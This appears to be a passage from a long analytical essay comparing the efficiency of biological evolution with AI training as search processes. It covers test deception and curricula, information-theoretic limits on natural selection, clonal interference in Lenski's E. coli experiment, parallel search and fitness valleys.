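Unlike fitness, an engineer's test is aimed at intelligence, but a system can pass the test without having the intelligence it was meant to measure. Natural selection doesn't have this problem with fitness. If a parasite leaves more descendants by stealing its host's food, its fitness really is higher.

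### Curricula, many objectives and text prediction

One remedy for deception is a curriculum, a series of tasks in which each prepares the system for the next. Shulman and Bostrom's graded tests are an example. Lehman and Stanley object that the engineer must already know the intermediate steps, which may be impossible to work out in advance for ambitious goals. This objection is strong where nobody has reached the goal before, but weaker for human-level intelligence, because people know a good deal about the order in which children learn to speak, count and reason. However, a child has a brain that evolved to learn from such lessons, so the same order may not suit a search that still has to find a design for that kind of brain.

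An engineer can also use many objectives at once, so that a candidate stuck on one can still make progress on another. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, tried this on the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The puzzle is deceptive because a tour that misses only one square may look nothing like a complete one. They divided the board into regions and scored each separately. To pick a parent, their program put the regions in random order and kept only the candidates that did best on the first, then the best of those on the next, and so on. A candidate that did very well in one region could therefore be picked even if its total score was poor.

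With 16 or 64 regions and the same number of evaluations, this method found longer tours than MAP-Elites, a popular algorithm that keeps the best candidate found for each type of behaviour. The method also found the best solution faster in a deceptive maze, although MAP-Elites and similar techniques generally explored better on problems without deception. Lehman and Stanley had already noted that splitting an objective can make a problem easier or harder, and that several objectives together can still be deceptive. Boldi and colleagues' results suggest that splitting helps on small problems whose parts are easy to define, but it is less obvious how to divide up intelligence.

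The broadest objective in wide use is the prediction of text. In pretraining, a model reads a very large body of mostly human-written data and learns to predict each next word or piece of a word. Its penalty for each prediction is:

penalty = −log₂(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

A model that gave the correct word a probability of one quarter has a penalty of 2 bits, and raising that probability to one half reduces the penalty to 1 bit. The penalty therefore reflects small improvements, which a pass-or-fail reasoning test does not. The text also contains something like a curriculum that nobody had to design. Predicting some words requires only grammar, while others require facts and a few require following a long argument, so both weak and strong models have room to improve.

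Prediction is also harder to cheat at than a programming test, because the model cannot change the text it has to predict. It can memorise passages, but developers can check for this by testing it on text it has not seen. Prediction is still only a proxy for intelligence. Most words take little reasoning to predict, and the objective does not directly reward answers that are better than a typical human's. Pretraining also passes on human knowledge, a benefit separate from its value as an objective. Developers usually then train the model on narrower scores, which gives it new opportunities to cheat.

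Engineers can also improve the tests during the search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that a fixed standard of evaluation is vulnerable to cheating and eventually stops distinguishing between good systems. Its program evolves the evaluators along with the agents, and adopts a new evaluator only if it passes a check against known correct answers. This check is meant to stop agents and evaluators from drifting together towards meaningless high scores, but it also limits the method to tasks with reliable answers to check against.

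### Where the advantage is largest

Direct scoring is therefore most useful where checking an answer is easy and reliable, as with a mathematical proof or the result of a game. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) concludes that AI systems can make nontrivial discoveries when their designers supply a reliable evaluator, a clear objective and a structured search. It adds that these systems do not yet decide for themselves when to change the evaluation, so people still have to notice when a score has stopped being useful.

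Testing may be the bottleneck for abilities such as long-term planning or judgement in unfamiliar situations. A reliable test of whether a plan works over five years could take five years, and a quicker test would be a proxy that a system might learn to satisfy without planning any better. Engineers would then have to use some of the computation they save to check results and to keep candidates that score badly for now. The saving from direct scoring is probably still large, because natural selection's measure was so noisy, but these experiments don't show how many orders of magnitude it is.

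## How much natural selection can learn from each generation

A search needs fewer tests if it has a better score or keeps more information from each test. An engineer can record everything that happens during a test, whereas natural selection only changes how common each gene variant is in the next generation. Biologists have tried since the 1950s to calculate how large that change can be, and their estimates for the human lineage differ by a factor of hundreds or more.

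We can measure how much natural selection learns by treating each generation as a channel that carries information from the environment into the genome. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. Suppose half of a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and blue-eyed animals leave more offspring until every animal has blue eyes. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, counts this as a gain of one bit, because selection has narrowed two eye colors to one.

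According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura was among the first to describe adaptation as a way of obtaining information about the environment. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) makes this link exact by showing that the rate at which selection raises fitness is proportional to the information the population acquires, which comes only from differences in fitness.

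### How one improvement spreads

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, considers a single mutation in a population that stays at 100,000. Its carriers have 1.03 times as many offspring as other animals, so the selection coefficient s, the relative advantage, is 0.03. Even a mutation this good will probably disappear, because at first only one animal carries it, and that animal may die young or happen not to pass it on.

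The chance p that the mutation spreads follows from a short argument. Each copy leaves an average of 1 + s copies in the next generation, with random variation around that number. The mutation disappears only if the line of descent from every one of those copies dies out, which gives:

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When s is small, the solution is about p = 2s, or 6% here. The size of the population makes no difference, because chance mostly decides the mutation's fate while it is still rare.

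If the mutation gets through this stage, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about 3% per generation. It starts at about 1 to 100,000 and has to reach about 100,000 to 1, so:

generations to spread = 2 ln(N) / s = 2 × 11.513 / 0.03 ≈ 768

At 25 years per generation, a single 3% improvement takes about 19,000 years to reach everyone. The mutation may also take a long time to occur. In a population of a million, with a 10^-8 chance of a copying error at each DNA letter, one particular error happens about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading, the average wait for one that spreads is about 1,700 generations. The wait is shorter in larger populations and when several different mutations would have the same effect.

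An improvement in one species also stays in that species, apart from rare gene transfers, so foxes don't benefit when snakes evolve better venom. A programmer who finds a 3% improvement can put it in the next version and post it online for others to use.

### Haldane's cost of selection

Each variant spreads slowly, and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who derived the 2s formula in 1927, argued in 1957 that thousands cannot spread at the same time to make up for this. For a new variant to replace an old one, animals without the new variant must die or fail to breed more often than the rest, and a species can lose only a limited number of animals per generation.

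The total loss is easy to calculate for organisms with one copy of each gene. When a share x of the population carries the variant, roughly s(1 − x) of the population is lost in that generation for lacking it. The share x grows by s × x(1 − x) per generation. Dividing the loss by the growth gives a loss of 1/x for each unit of increase in x, and adding this up from x = 1/N to x = 1 gives:

total loss = ln(N) × population size

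For a population of 100,000, this is 11.5 times the population, or about 1.15 million animals. The total does not depend on the selection coefficient, because a stronger advantage causes more deaths per generation but over fewer generations. For organisms that carry two copies of each gene, Haldane put the typical loss at about 30 times the population size. If selection could remove about a tenth of each generation for this purpose, one replacement would take 300 generations.

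The calculation assumes that each replacement requires separate deaths. That is doubtful, because the death of one animal that lacks ten useful variants contributes to selection for all ten.

### MacKay's model with and without sex

Kimura and later Worden expressed the limit in bits. If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 can replace them. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, or 3 bits. In general:

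maximum bits per generation = log₂(offspring per pair / 2)

With four offspring per pair, the limit is 1 bit per generation. That limit covers all traits across the whole population, so brains share it with immune systems and digestion. In Worden's illustration, the nervous system gets a tenth of a bit.

Real populations may stay well below the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. No animal would get all 40 bits by luck, so he divides the change into ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. At each stage, about one animal in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and these animals' type takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

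The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half become the next parents.

Without sex, a child is a copy of one parent with some number u of random changes. If a share f of the positions is good, a change does harm with probability f and helps with probability 1 − f, so the changes lower average fitness by (2f − 1)u. They also make the children differ, by about √u. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about √u, once one allows for differences that remain from earlier generations. The net result is:

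gain = √u − (2f − 1)u, which is at most 1 / (4(2f − 1))

If three quarters of the positions are good, a population at the best mutation rate gains half a good position per generation. The gain exceeds one position only while fewer than five eighths are good. This is why MacKay gives a limit of roughly 1 bit per generation for evolution without sex.

With sex, a child takes some positions from each parent. If half the positions are good, the number of good ones has a standard deviation of √G/2 among the children, and shuffling restores most of that spread every generation without any new mutations. Keeping the fitter half of a bell-shaped distribution raises its average by 0.8 standard deviations:

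gain ≈ 0.8 × √G/2 = 0.4√G

For a genome of 10^8 positions, that is 4,000 positions in one generation. The gain shrinks as the good versions become common.

A small simulation gave MacKay's side some support. In a follow-up to his essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky had accepted the 1-bit limit and calculated that selection could protect at most 25 megabytes of the human genome from copying errors. His own program, with sex and four children per pair, did not reproduce the result. Another programmer's version suggested that selection could maintain far more. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation, though he still thought about 1 bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution better than thousands of bits did.

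Worden rejects MacKay's model because it adds up the effects of separate genes. He points out that a protein's function depends on how the whole molecule folds, and that a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. This part of the objection is weaker than it looks, because MacKay's selection depends only on which animals rank highest, and multiplying many small advantages gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. The objection is stronger for changes that are useful only in combination, as many changes to a brain's wiring may be, and sex can break up such combinations as well as create them.

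### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, avoid the assumption that effects add up. They define information as the difference that selection makes to the outcome, comparing how likely each state of the population is under selection with how likely it would be under mutation and chance alone. If selection dictates the DNA letter at n sites and leaves the rest random, the genome holds 2n bits, because each letter is one of four. They then prove that:

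information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction, because with sex each child has two parents that selection helped to choose. C, the cost of selection, measures how unequal the animals' fitness is. It is the average of w × log₂(w), where w is an animal's expected number of offspring divided by the population's average. If half the animals have no offspring and the other half have twice the average, C is ½ × 2 × log₂(2) = 1 bit.

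The older limit would be that 1 bit, while the new bound for 10,000 animals with sex is 20,000 bits. A population gets close to the bound only if selection on each variant is weak. When selection is strong, most of it goes toward making a variant spread faster, which doesn't affect the final state of the population. For Yudkowsky's 3% mutation, the paper's formulas give an average gain of about 0.7 bits per new mutation, including the 94% that disappear, while the bound would permit about 130 bits.

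Many measurable traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, so weak selection on each gene is realistic. Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes that sex reshuffled freely. Selection amounting to only 0.0012 bits per generation maintained 88 bits of information. In similar simulations without the reshuffling, the same amount of selection maintained less information.

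### What the bounds allow for humans

About 250,000 generations, or 6 million years, separate living people from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees. The four results allow very different amounts of change in that time.

| Result | Main assumptions | What 250,000 generations allow |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane's cost | Every replacement needs its own deaths, one per 300 generations | About 830 replacements |
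| Worden's limit | Four offspring per pair; counts information in traits | 250,000 bits |
| MacKay's model with sex | Effects add up; the fitter half breeds; 10^8 positions | All 10^8 positions, within tens of thousands of generations |
| Hledík and colleagues' bound | 10,000 breeding individuals; a cost of 0.03 bits, all of it spent on new information | 1.5 × 10^8 bits |

The last row uses the inputs from the paper's human example, which give 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations this would add up to 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. Hledík and colleagues say this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier changes.

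Worden infers from his lower limit that human brains are mostly larger versions of other primate brains, with very little new design. Human brains grew quickly for about 2 million years, or 80,000 generations of 25 years each (his figure of 10,000 appears to be a slip). At a tenth of a bit per generation, that adds at most 8,000 bits to a design that could have gathered up to 10 million bits over 500 million years. If the higher bounds are nearer the truth, the inference fails, although the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains would still support his conclusion.

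Biologists don't agree on what to count, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Worden dismisses MacKay's measure of information as meaningless, and *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another measure but claims only a prima facie case for it.

An engineer would care more about the information gained per test. With 10,000 breeding individuals, a gain of 600 bits per generation is 0.06 bits per life. MacKay's model starts faster, at 4,000 positions per generation, but that is still only 0.4 positions per life. At 1 bit per generation, it takes 10,000 lives to gain one bit.

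### Computation spent per bit

The 750 megabytes in Cotra's estimate for the human genome are 6 × 10^9 bits, the most that its 3 billion DNA letters can hold. Dividing the evolution anchor by this number gives:

10^41 FLOP / (6 × 10^9 bits) ≈ 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP per bit

At Cotra's estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a human life up to age 32, that is about 17 million lifetimes for each bit.

This figure is only illustrative, and some of its errors make it too low. Hledík and colleagues think the genome probably holds far less information than its maximum, and some of that information dates from before the first neurons, a period the anchor leaves out. Counting only the 10 million bits that Worden allows for a brain raises the figure to 10^34 FLOP per bit.

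A larger error probably goes the other way, because the division attributes all of the anchor's computation to one species. The anchor covers all animals with neurons, nearly all of which were not human ancestors, and their lineages accumulated information as well. For the human lineage alone, 10,000 breeding individuals who live to 32 use 10^28 FLOP per generation. This works out to 10^28 FLOP per bit at Worden's limit, or about 1.7 × 10^25 at 600 bits per generation. The lower figure is still about seven times the computation used to train PaLM. Bits in a genome and numbers in a neural network are not interchangeable, though, and one bit that changes how a whole brain develops could matter a great deal.

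### The overhead of a lifetime

The computation per bit is so high because each test is a whole life of growth, feeding and survival, with the brain running throughout. Each test also takes a long time, since hominins took years to mature and more computation would not have sped this up.

Almost everything the brain learned also disappears when the animal dies. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) uses this loss to argue against the prediction that the abilities of AI systems will jump suddenly, as human abilities did once people began to accumulate culture. In his view, the human jump happened because billions of times more effort had gone into learning within lifetimes than into changing genes, and the results were lost at each death until culture let people keep a little of them.

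Pope estimates that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into culture, culture still gets about 120,000 updates for each generation of natural selection. He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The ratio is very rough. It treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, although Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more. If selection gained 600 bits per generation and each brain update were worth only one bit, the ratio would fall to 200. The fraction that culture keeps is also a guess. But history supports the direction of the claim, since people went from the first farms to computers in about 500 generations, fewer than a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage needs to spread through 100,000 people.

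This comparison shows that brains learn quickly, but natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce them. An engineer who wants the same speed still has to find a design that learns well, but can avoid running a full lifetime of learning every time the design changes.

The simplest way to save computation is to copy a trained network. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a copy needs no further training. Each new person, by contrast, needs another 10^24 FLOP of experience to reach age 32. Developers can also save checkpoints, copies of the weights at some point during training, and go back to one if a later change makes the network worse.

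Developers can also stop a run early. Suppose they want to compare 1,024 designs, and a full training run takes one unit of compute. Training all of them fully would take 1,024 units. They could instead give each design 1/1,024 of a run, keep the better half, double the training of those, and repeat until one design has had a full run. If they resume each run from a checkpoint, the first round takes one unit and the ten later rounds take half a unit each. The total is 6 units, about 1/170 as much.

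Early stopping fails if the best design starts slowly. Natural selection also stops many tests early, since most animals in many species die young, but the ones that die aren't always the slow learners.

Developers also try out changes on small models. Pope cites OpenAI, which predicted some aspects of the performance of GPT-4, a 2023 language model, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He guesses that all the tuning for GPT-4 used less computation than the final training run. Natural selection had nothing similar. Testing a change in a worm takes few resources, but it doesn't show how the change would work in an ape.

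Pope acknowledges that AI developers do discard some learning, since they usually train each new model from scratch. He thinks this matters much less than it did for evolution, because each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before, so reusing all the earlier computation would add comparatively little. Developers also keep their code, data and the results of failed experiments.

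## What evolution's huge populations were worth

Natural selection gained little information from each life, but it tested an enormous number of lives at once. These huge populations made up for its slow generations less than they seem to, because a test can build only on the results of earlier tests, not on tests run at the same time.

### Counting the organisms

Shulman and Bostrom put the number of prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) alive today at 4 to 6 × 10^30, insects at 10^19, and humans before farming at fewer than 10^7. The insect figure dates from 1952 and may be too high. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combines thousands of measurements from about 500 sites and estimates that the soil holds about 10^19 arthropods, give or take a factor of two. About 95% are mites and springtails, which most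 biologists do not class as insects. That leaves around 5 × 10^17 other soil arthropods, plus those above ground, which are harder to count.

The evolution anchor leaves out prokaryotes because they have no neurons. Most of the organisms it does count are nematodes, which Cotra estimates number 10^21. If an average life lasted twelve days, as assumed earlier, the anchor's 10^31 lives are about 10^10 generations in sequence, with 10^21 animals alive in each.

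A simple model shows why that split matters. Suppose the scores of a design's variants follow a bell curve around the score of the original. The best of 1,000 variants will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the original on average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. If the engineer instead divides the same 1,000 tests into ten rounds of 100, starting each round from the best variant so far, each round adds about 2.5 standard deviations, for a total of about 25. That assumes later rounds offer as much room for improvement as the first, which is optimistic.

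### Effective population size and the drift barrier

One clear advantage of a large population is that chance matters less in it. The relevant number is the effective population size, N_e, which is the size of an idealised population whose gene frequencies would drift as fast as those of the real one. It is often much smaller than the head count, because some individuals leave many descendants and most leave few or none. Ascensao, Yu and Hallatschek (2026), in *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations*, use the relation:

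N_e = N / variance in the number of descendants

Two laboratory populations of bacteria began from nearly identical ancestors, but genetic drift became 1.5 to 5 times stronger in one of them, mostly because the number of descendants per cell came to vary more. A useful mutation was about half as likely to get established in that population.

Drift sets a lower limit on the advantages that selection can act on. Consider a variant that half the population carries. Over about N_e generations, chance alone can eliminate it or spread it to everyone. In the same period, selection shifts its frequency by an amount on the order of s × N_e, so if that product is well below 1, selection hardly affects the outcome. Selection is therefore reliable only when:

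s > about 1 / N_e

This limit is called the drift barrier. Hledík and colleagues use a figure of 10,000 breeding individuals for humans, which puts the barrier at an advantage of 0.01%. A variant that improved reasoning but gave its carriers less than 0.01% more children would spread or disappear almost entirely by luck. With 10 million breeding individuals, selection could act on advantages a thousand times smaller.

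The barrier also lets slightly harmful mutations spread. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* reports a simulation of 200,000 generations in which 56,255 harmful mutations and 6,387 beneficial ones spread to the whole population. Each harmful mutation reduced fitness by about 0.004% and each beneficial one raised it by about 0.4%, so on those averages the harm cancelled roughly 8% of the gain. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* describes genomes as constantly damaged in some places and restored in others, so some useful mutations only repair damage caused by drift.

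### When improvements compete

A larger population also produces more useful mutations, but it can't always use them. Desai and Fisher (2007), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, analyse a population that reproduces without sex. Each offspring has a chance U of carrying a new mutation that raises fitness by s. In a small population, such mutations are so rare that each one spreads before the next gets established, and fitness rises at a speed of:

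speed = N × U × s²

N × U useful mutations appear per generation. A fraction s of them survive the early stage when chance could eliminate them (2s in the earlier model, which treats reproduction slightly differently), and each survivor adds s to fitness, so doubling the population doubles the speed of adaptation.

In a larger population, the next useful mutation arrives before the last one has finished spreading. If two arise in different cells, neither lineage can obtain the other's mutation without sex, so the descendants of at least one of them will die out. Biologists call this competition clonal interference. Desai and Fisher reserve the term for cases where a stronger mutation overtakes a weaker one. They concentrate on a second effect, in which a mutation in a cell that already carries several improvements beats an equally good mutation in an ordinary cell. Only mutations in the few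 fittest cells have a lasting effect, and additional cells are nearly all ordinary ones. The speed becomes approximately:

speed ≈ 2s² × ln(N × s) / (ln(s / U))²

It now grows only with the logarithm of population size. The table uses s = 0.01 and U = 10^-5, which are illustrative values.

| Population | Useful mutations established per generation | Generations for each improvement the population keeps |
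|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10^6 | 0.1 | about 260 |
| 10^9 | 100 | about 150 |
| 10^12 | 100,000 | about 100 |

Going from a thousand individuals to a million makes adaptation almost 40 times faster. Going from a million to a billion makes it only 1.75 times faster, so a population of a billion goes through about 570 times as many lives for each improvement as a population of a million.

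The formula assumes that all improvements are the same size, that their effects add up and that the supply never runs out. It applies less well to animals, since sex can combine useful mutations from different lineages. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* says that biologists know little about how much interference remains.

Laboratory populations show this waste. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing* tracked the mutations that became common enough to detect in three evolution experiments. Of these, 63% later declined, and 36% had disappeared by the end of the experiments.

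### The long-term E. coli experiment

The biologist Richard Lenski began the longest-running experiment of this kind in 1988, with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them. The experiment restarted at 82,000 generations in September 2025 after moving between universities, and researchers had frozen the 82,500-generation samples by late November (Barrick 2025, *Return of the coli*).

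Each flask reaches about 5 × 10^8 cells a day. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski recalls thinking that a population this small might let him see mutations spread one at a time. But useful mutations turned out to be abundant even at this size. The populations accumulated about 7.5 mutations each in the first 2,000 generations, over about 300 days. That is about 20 billion cells per mutation kept, and not all of those mutations were necessarily useful.

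Several branches of a population often coexisted for long periods, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), although the researchers had expected each useful mutation to drive its competitors extinct. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* finds prominent clonal interference in 9 of the 12 populations. Some branches coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, probably because they used the flask's resources differently.

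The most striking change was the ability to grow on citrate, a chemical in the medium that *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that it took more than 30,000 generations for any population to evolve this ability, although each had tested billions of mutations. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, cells in one flask began to grow on citrate. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) shows that they could eventually reach about four times the ancestor's density. At 80,000 generations, Barrick still counted only one citrate-using population among the 12.

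Blount and colleagues then tested the frozen samples to see whether the change had needed only one rare mutation. They found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the ancestor, or among 9 × 10^12 cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce citrate users, so some earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, must have made the change possible.

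The successful flask had grown only about 2.3 × 10^12 cells by generation 31,000, about a quarter as many as the ancestral cells that failed in the test. Its history of earlier changes therefore mattered more than additional cells would have. That history wasn't enough by itself, since the other 11 flasks had grown for just as long. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, conclude that the innovation depended on a lineage keeping its potential to adapt until competition subsided. If they are right, a steady supply of competing improvements can delay a rare innovation by eliminating the lineages that might have reached it.

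It is uncertain how far these results extend to animals. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), Lenski stresses that evolution in the flasks is strictly asexual and that the environment is about as simple as he could make it. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* also found widespread interference and fitness gains that slowed over time, but it cast doubt on whether stable coexistence is general.

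### The small populations behind human intelligence

The last steps to human intelligence took relatively few lives. Hominin brains tripled in size over about 120,000 generations, with fewer than 10^7 individuals alive at a time. That is at most 1.2 × 10^12 lives, fewer than the number of ancestral bacteria that Blount and colleagues tested for citrate use. A hominin life is a much more demanding test than a cell division, and these hominins inherited a brain that much larger populations of earlier animals had helped to shape. But the final stage shows that a search with a good starting point can make a lot of progress with few candidates. Insects have been numerous for hundreds of millions of years without evolving similar intelligence, though their small bodies and short lives may explain that better than any weakness of parallel search.

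Applying the logarithmic formula to the whole anchor would greatly overestimate the saving. With s = 0.01, the formula implies that a population of 10^6 would need only about five times as many generations as a population of 10^21 to gain the same fitness, which would cut the number of lives by about 14 orders of magnitude. But the world's nematodes were never a single population, and many of their relatives reproduce sexually. The formula also counts only small, common improvements, and large populations help most with rare ones.

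### What large numbers do add

Suppose an innovation needs two particular copying errors in the same animal, each with a chance of 10^-8. The chance of both is 10^-16. Among 10^12 animals, both errors would occur together about once in 10,000 generations. Among 10^7 hominins, that would take about a billion generations, or 25 billion years, unless one of the errors became common first. Small populations are therefore practically unable to produce innovations of this kind.

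Separate lineages also protect a search against bad luck, because one can get stuck while another continues. If each of Lenski's 12 flasks had a one in 12 chance of evolving citrate use by now, there was a 65% chance that at least one would succeed. Mutations in different species also don't compete for a place in the same gene pool, so they avoid the interference that slows a single population.

Innovations can also create further diversity. Turner and colleagues found that the citrate users released other nutrients into the medium, and that both they and the neighbours that could not use citrate evolved to use these nutrients. The flask went from one limiting food source to at least five. If something similar happened often in the history of life, some of evolution's parallel tests created new environments that could select for different abilities. A search with a few identical candidates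 in a fixed environment would not get this benefit.

### Parallel work in AI

AI developers also run a lot of work in parallel, but they can combine the results more easily. During training, thousands of chips process different examples, and the program averages their results into one change to the network. No chip's work is discarded because another chip's was better. The returns still diminish, since quadrupling the number of examples only halves the random error in the average. Beyond some point, additional chips make each step more accurate but not much more useful.

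Parallel experiments resemble evolution more closely, but a developer can combine compatible improvements from separate teams in the next model, whereas two bacterial lineages cannot merge. Developers can also run many unrelated designs, much as evolution kept many lineages, though Shulman and Bostrom note that evaluating candidates is typically the most computationally demanding part of an evolutionary algorithm.

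Developers face something like the drift barrier too. If a model gets half the questions right on a 1,000-question test, its score has a random error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a real gain of half a point is easy to miss. Developers can detect smaller gains by adding questions or repeating the test, but a species has no comparable way to raise its effective population size.

The number of sequential steps is harder to reduce. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run 80 rounds, and at that pace 10,000 rounds would take almost five years. A search as deep as the anchor's 10^10 generations would need more than 300 years at one second per generation, however many chips it used. To match evolution within a few years, engineers therefore need each step to achieve far more than a generation of natural selection does.

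## Why evolution had to keep every intermediate form alive

One reason a generation of natural selection achieves so little is that it has to start from an animal that already works. Every human ancestor survived long enough to reproduce, so each change to the brain had to leave its owner able to feed, escape predators and breed. An engineer can take a machine apart, leave it in pieces for a year and rebuild it differently, but a lineage that stopped working for even one generation would go extinct. This constraint kept evolution from reaching many designs, however good they might eventually have been.

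### Working with what was already there

Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes something useful out of string and old cardboard. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job. In one of Jacob's examples, the lung, some freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus, the tube that leads to the stomach. Fish with a larger absorbing surface did better, so pouches formed and slowly grew into lungs.

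Jacob also described a partial way around the constraint. A copying error sometimes duplicates a whole gene. While one copy keeps its original function, mutations can build up more or less freely in the other and may eventually give it a new one. An animal could hardly carry a spare brain in the same way, because brains use so much energy.

Jacob compared the human brain to an old horse cart with a jet engine added, because he thought a new cortex for reasoning sat on top of older structures for emotion. This idea came from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean. Most neuroscientists have since dropped it, because other vertebrates have counterparts of the main parts of the human brain. Natural selection seems to have enlarged and rewired those parts more than it added new ones, which still fits Jacob's general point that evolution works by modifying what already exists.

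The vertebrate eye is a common example of a design that evolution could not easily undo. Jacob observed that the octopus eye works almost exactly like ours, except that its light-sensitive cells point toward the light and ours point away from it. Light therefore passes through layers of nerve cells before it reaches our light-sensitive cells. The nerve fibres also leave through a gap in the retina, creating a blind spot that octopus eyes lack. Turning the cells around would mean moving their nerve connections and blood supply too, and an animal with only some of these changes might see very badly.

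Having the nerve layers in front of our light-sensitive cells has advantages, however. A dark layer behind those cells recycles their pigment and clears away their worn-out tips, and it would block the light if it were in front. Physiologists have found that long cells called Müller cells guide light through the nerve layers with little loss. In the small area we use for reading, most of the nerve cells lie off to the side. Vertebrates may have kept this design partly because it works well, so the retina is only weak evidence that evolution could not reach a better eye.

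### Fitness valleys

Biologists often picture genomes as points on a landscape in which height represents fitness. Natural selection tends to move a population uphill until it reaches a local optimum, a genome that no single mutation would improve. A higher peak may exist elsewhere, but to reach it the population would have to cross a fitness valley, where the necessary mutations are harmful or useless individually and help only in combination. For example, a change to a signalling molecule may be useless until the receptor that detects it changes too.

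Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long such a crossing takes in asexual populations. In the simplest case, mutation A is harmful alone but beneficial together with mutation B. In a small population, A can spread to everyone by genetic drift before B occurs. In a large population, A almost never spreads that far, but small families of carriers keep appearing and dying out, and B may occur in one of them before it disappears.

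Suppose that a population has a million members and that each mutation has a 10^-8 chance of occurring per birth. A alone reduces fitness by 1%, while A and B together raise it by 1%. A then occurs about once in 100 generations. Its carriers do slightly worse than other animals, so their families usually die out quickly, and each occurrence of A produces only about 100 carriers on average. Each carrier has a 10^-8 chance of passing on B as well, and a new double mutant has about a 1% chance of surviving while it is still rare. The chance that one occurrence of A leads to success is therefore:

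100 × 10^-8 × 0.01 = 10^-8

With one occurrence every 100 generations, the average wait is 10^10 generations. In general, when A is clearly harmful:

wait ≈ δ / (N × μ² × s)

Here δ is the disadvantage of A alone, N is the population size, μ is the chance of each mutation, and s is the advantage of the pair. The formula holds when N × μ is well below 1 and the population is large enough that A rarely spreads to everyone.

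| Change needed | Chance that the initial mutation leads to success | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| One mutation with a 1% advantage | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Two mutations, A harmless alone | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million |
| Two mutations, A costs 1% alone | 1 in 100 million | 10 billion |

The longest wait is about as many generations as the evolution anchor's whole sequence, or 250 billion years at 25 years per generation. The wait is far shorter if A is harmless, because families carrying A can occasionally grow very large by luck, giving B many more chances to occur.

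A smaller population may cross the same valley sooner. In a population of 100, selection can't reliably remove a mutation that lowers fitness by 1%, so A can spread through the whole population by chance. Weissman and colleagues' formula for small populations then gives a wait of about 220 million generations, roughly 45 times shorter than for a million animals. But such a small population would also accumulate many other harmful mutations. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) found that splitting a population into groups connected by migration can also speed up a crossing significantly, but only if the groups are small enough for A to spread through one of them by chance.

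Large populations cross fitness valleys much faster when the intermediate stages are nearly harmless. If both intermediate stages were harmless, a large enough population with the same mutation rates would wait only about 30 times longer for three mutations than for two. Weissman and colleagues caution that biologists know very little about which fitness landscapes are typical in nature, so these calculations don't show how often valleys held evolution back.

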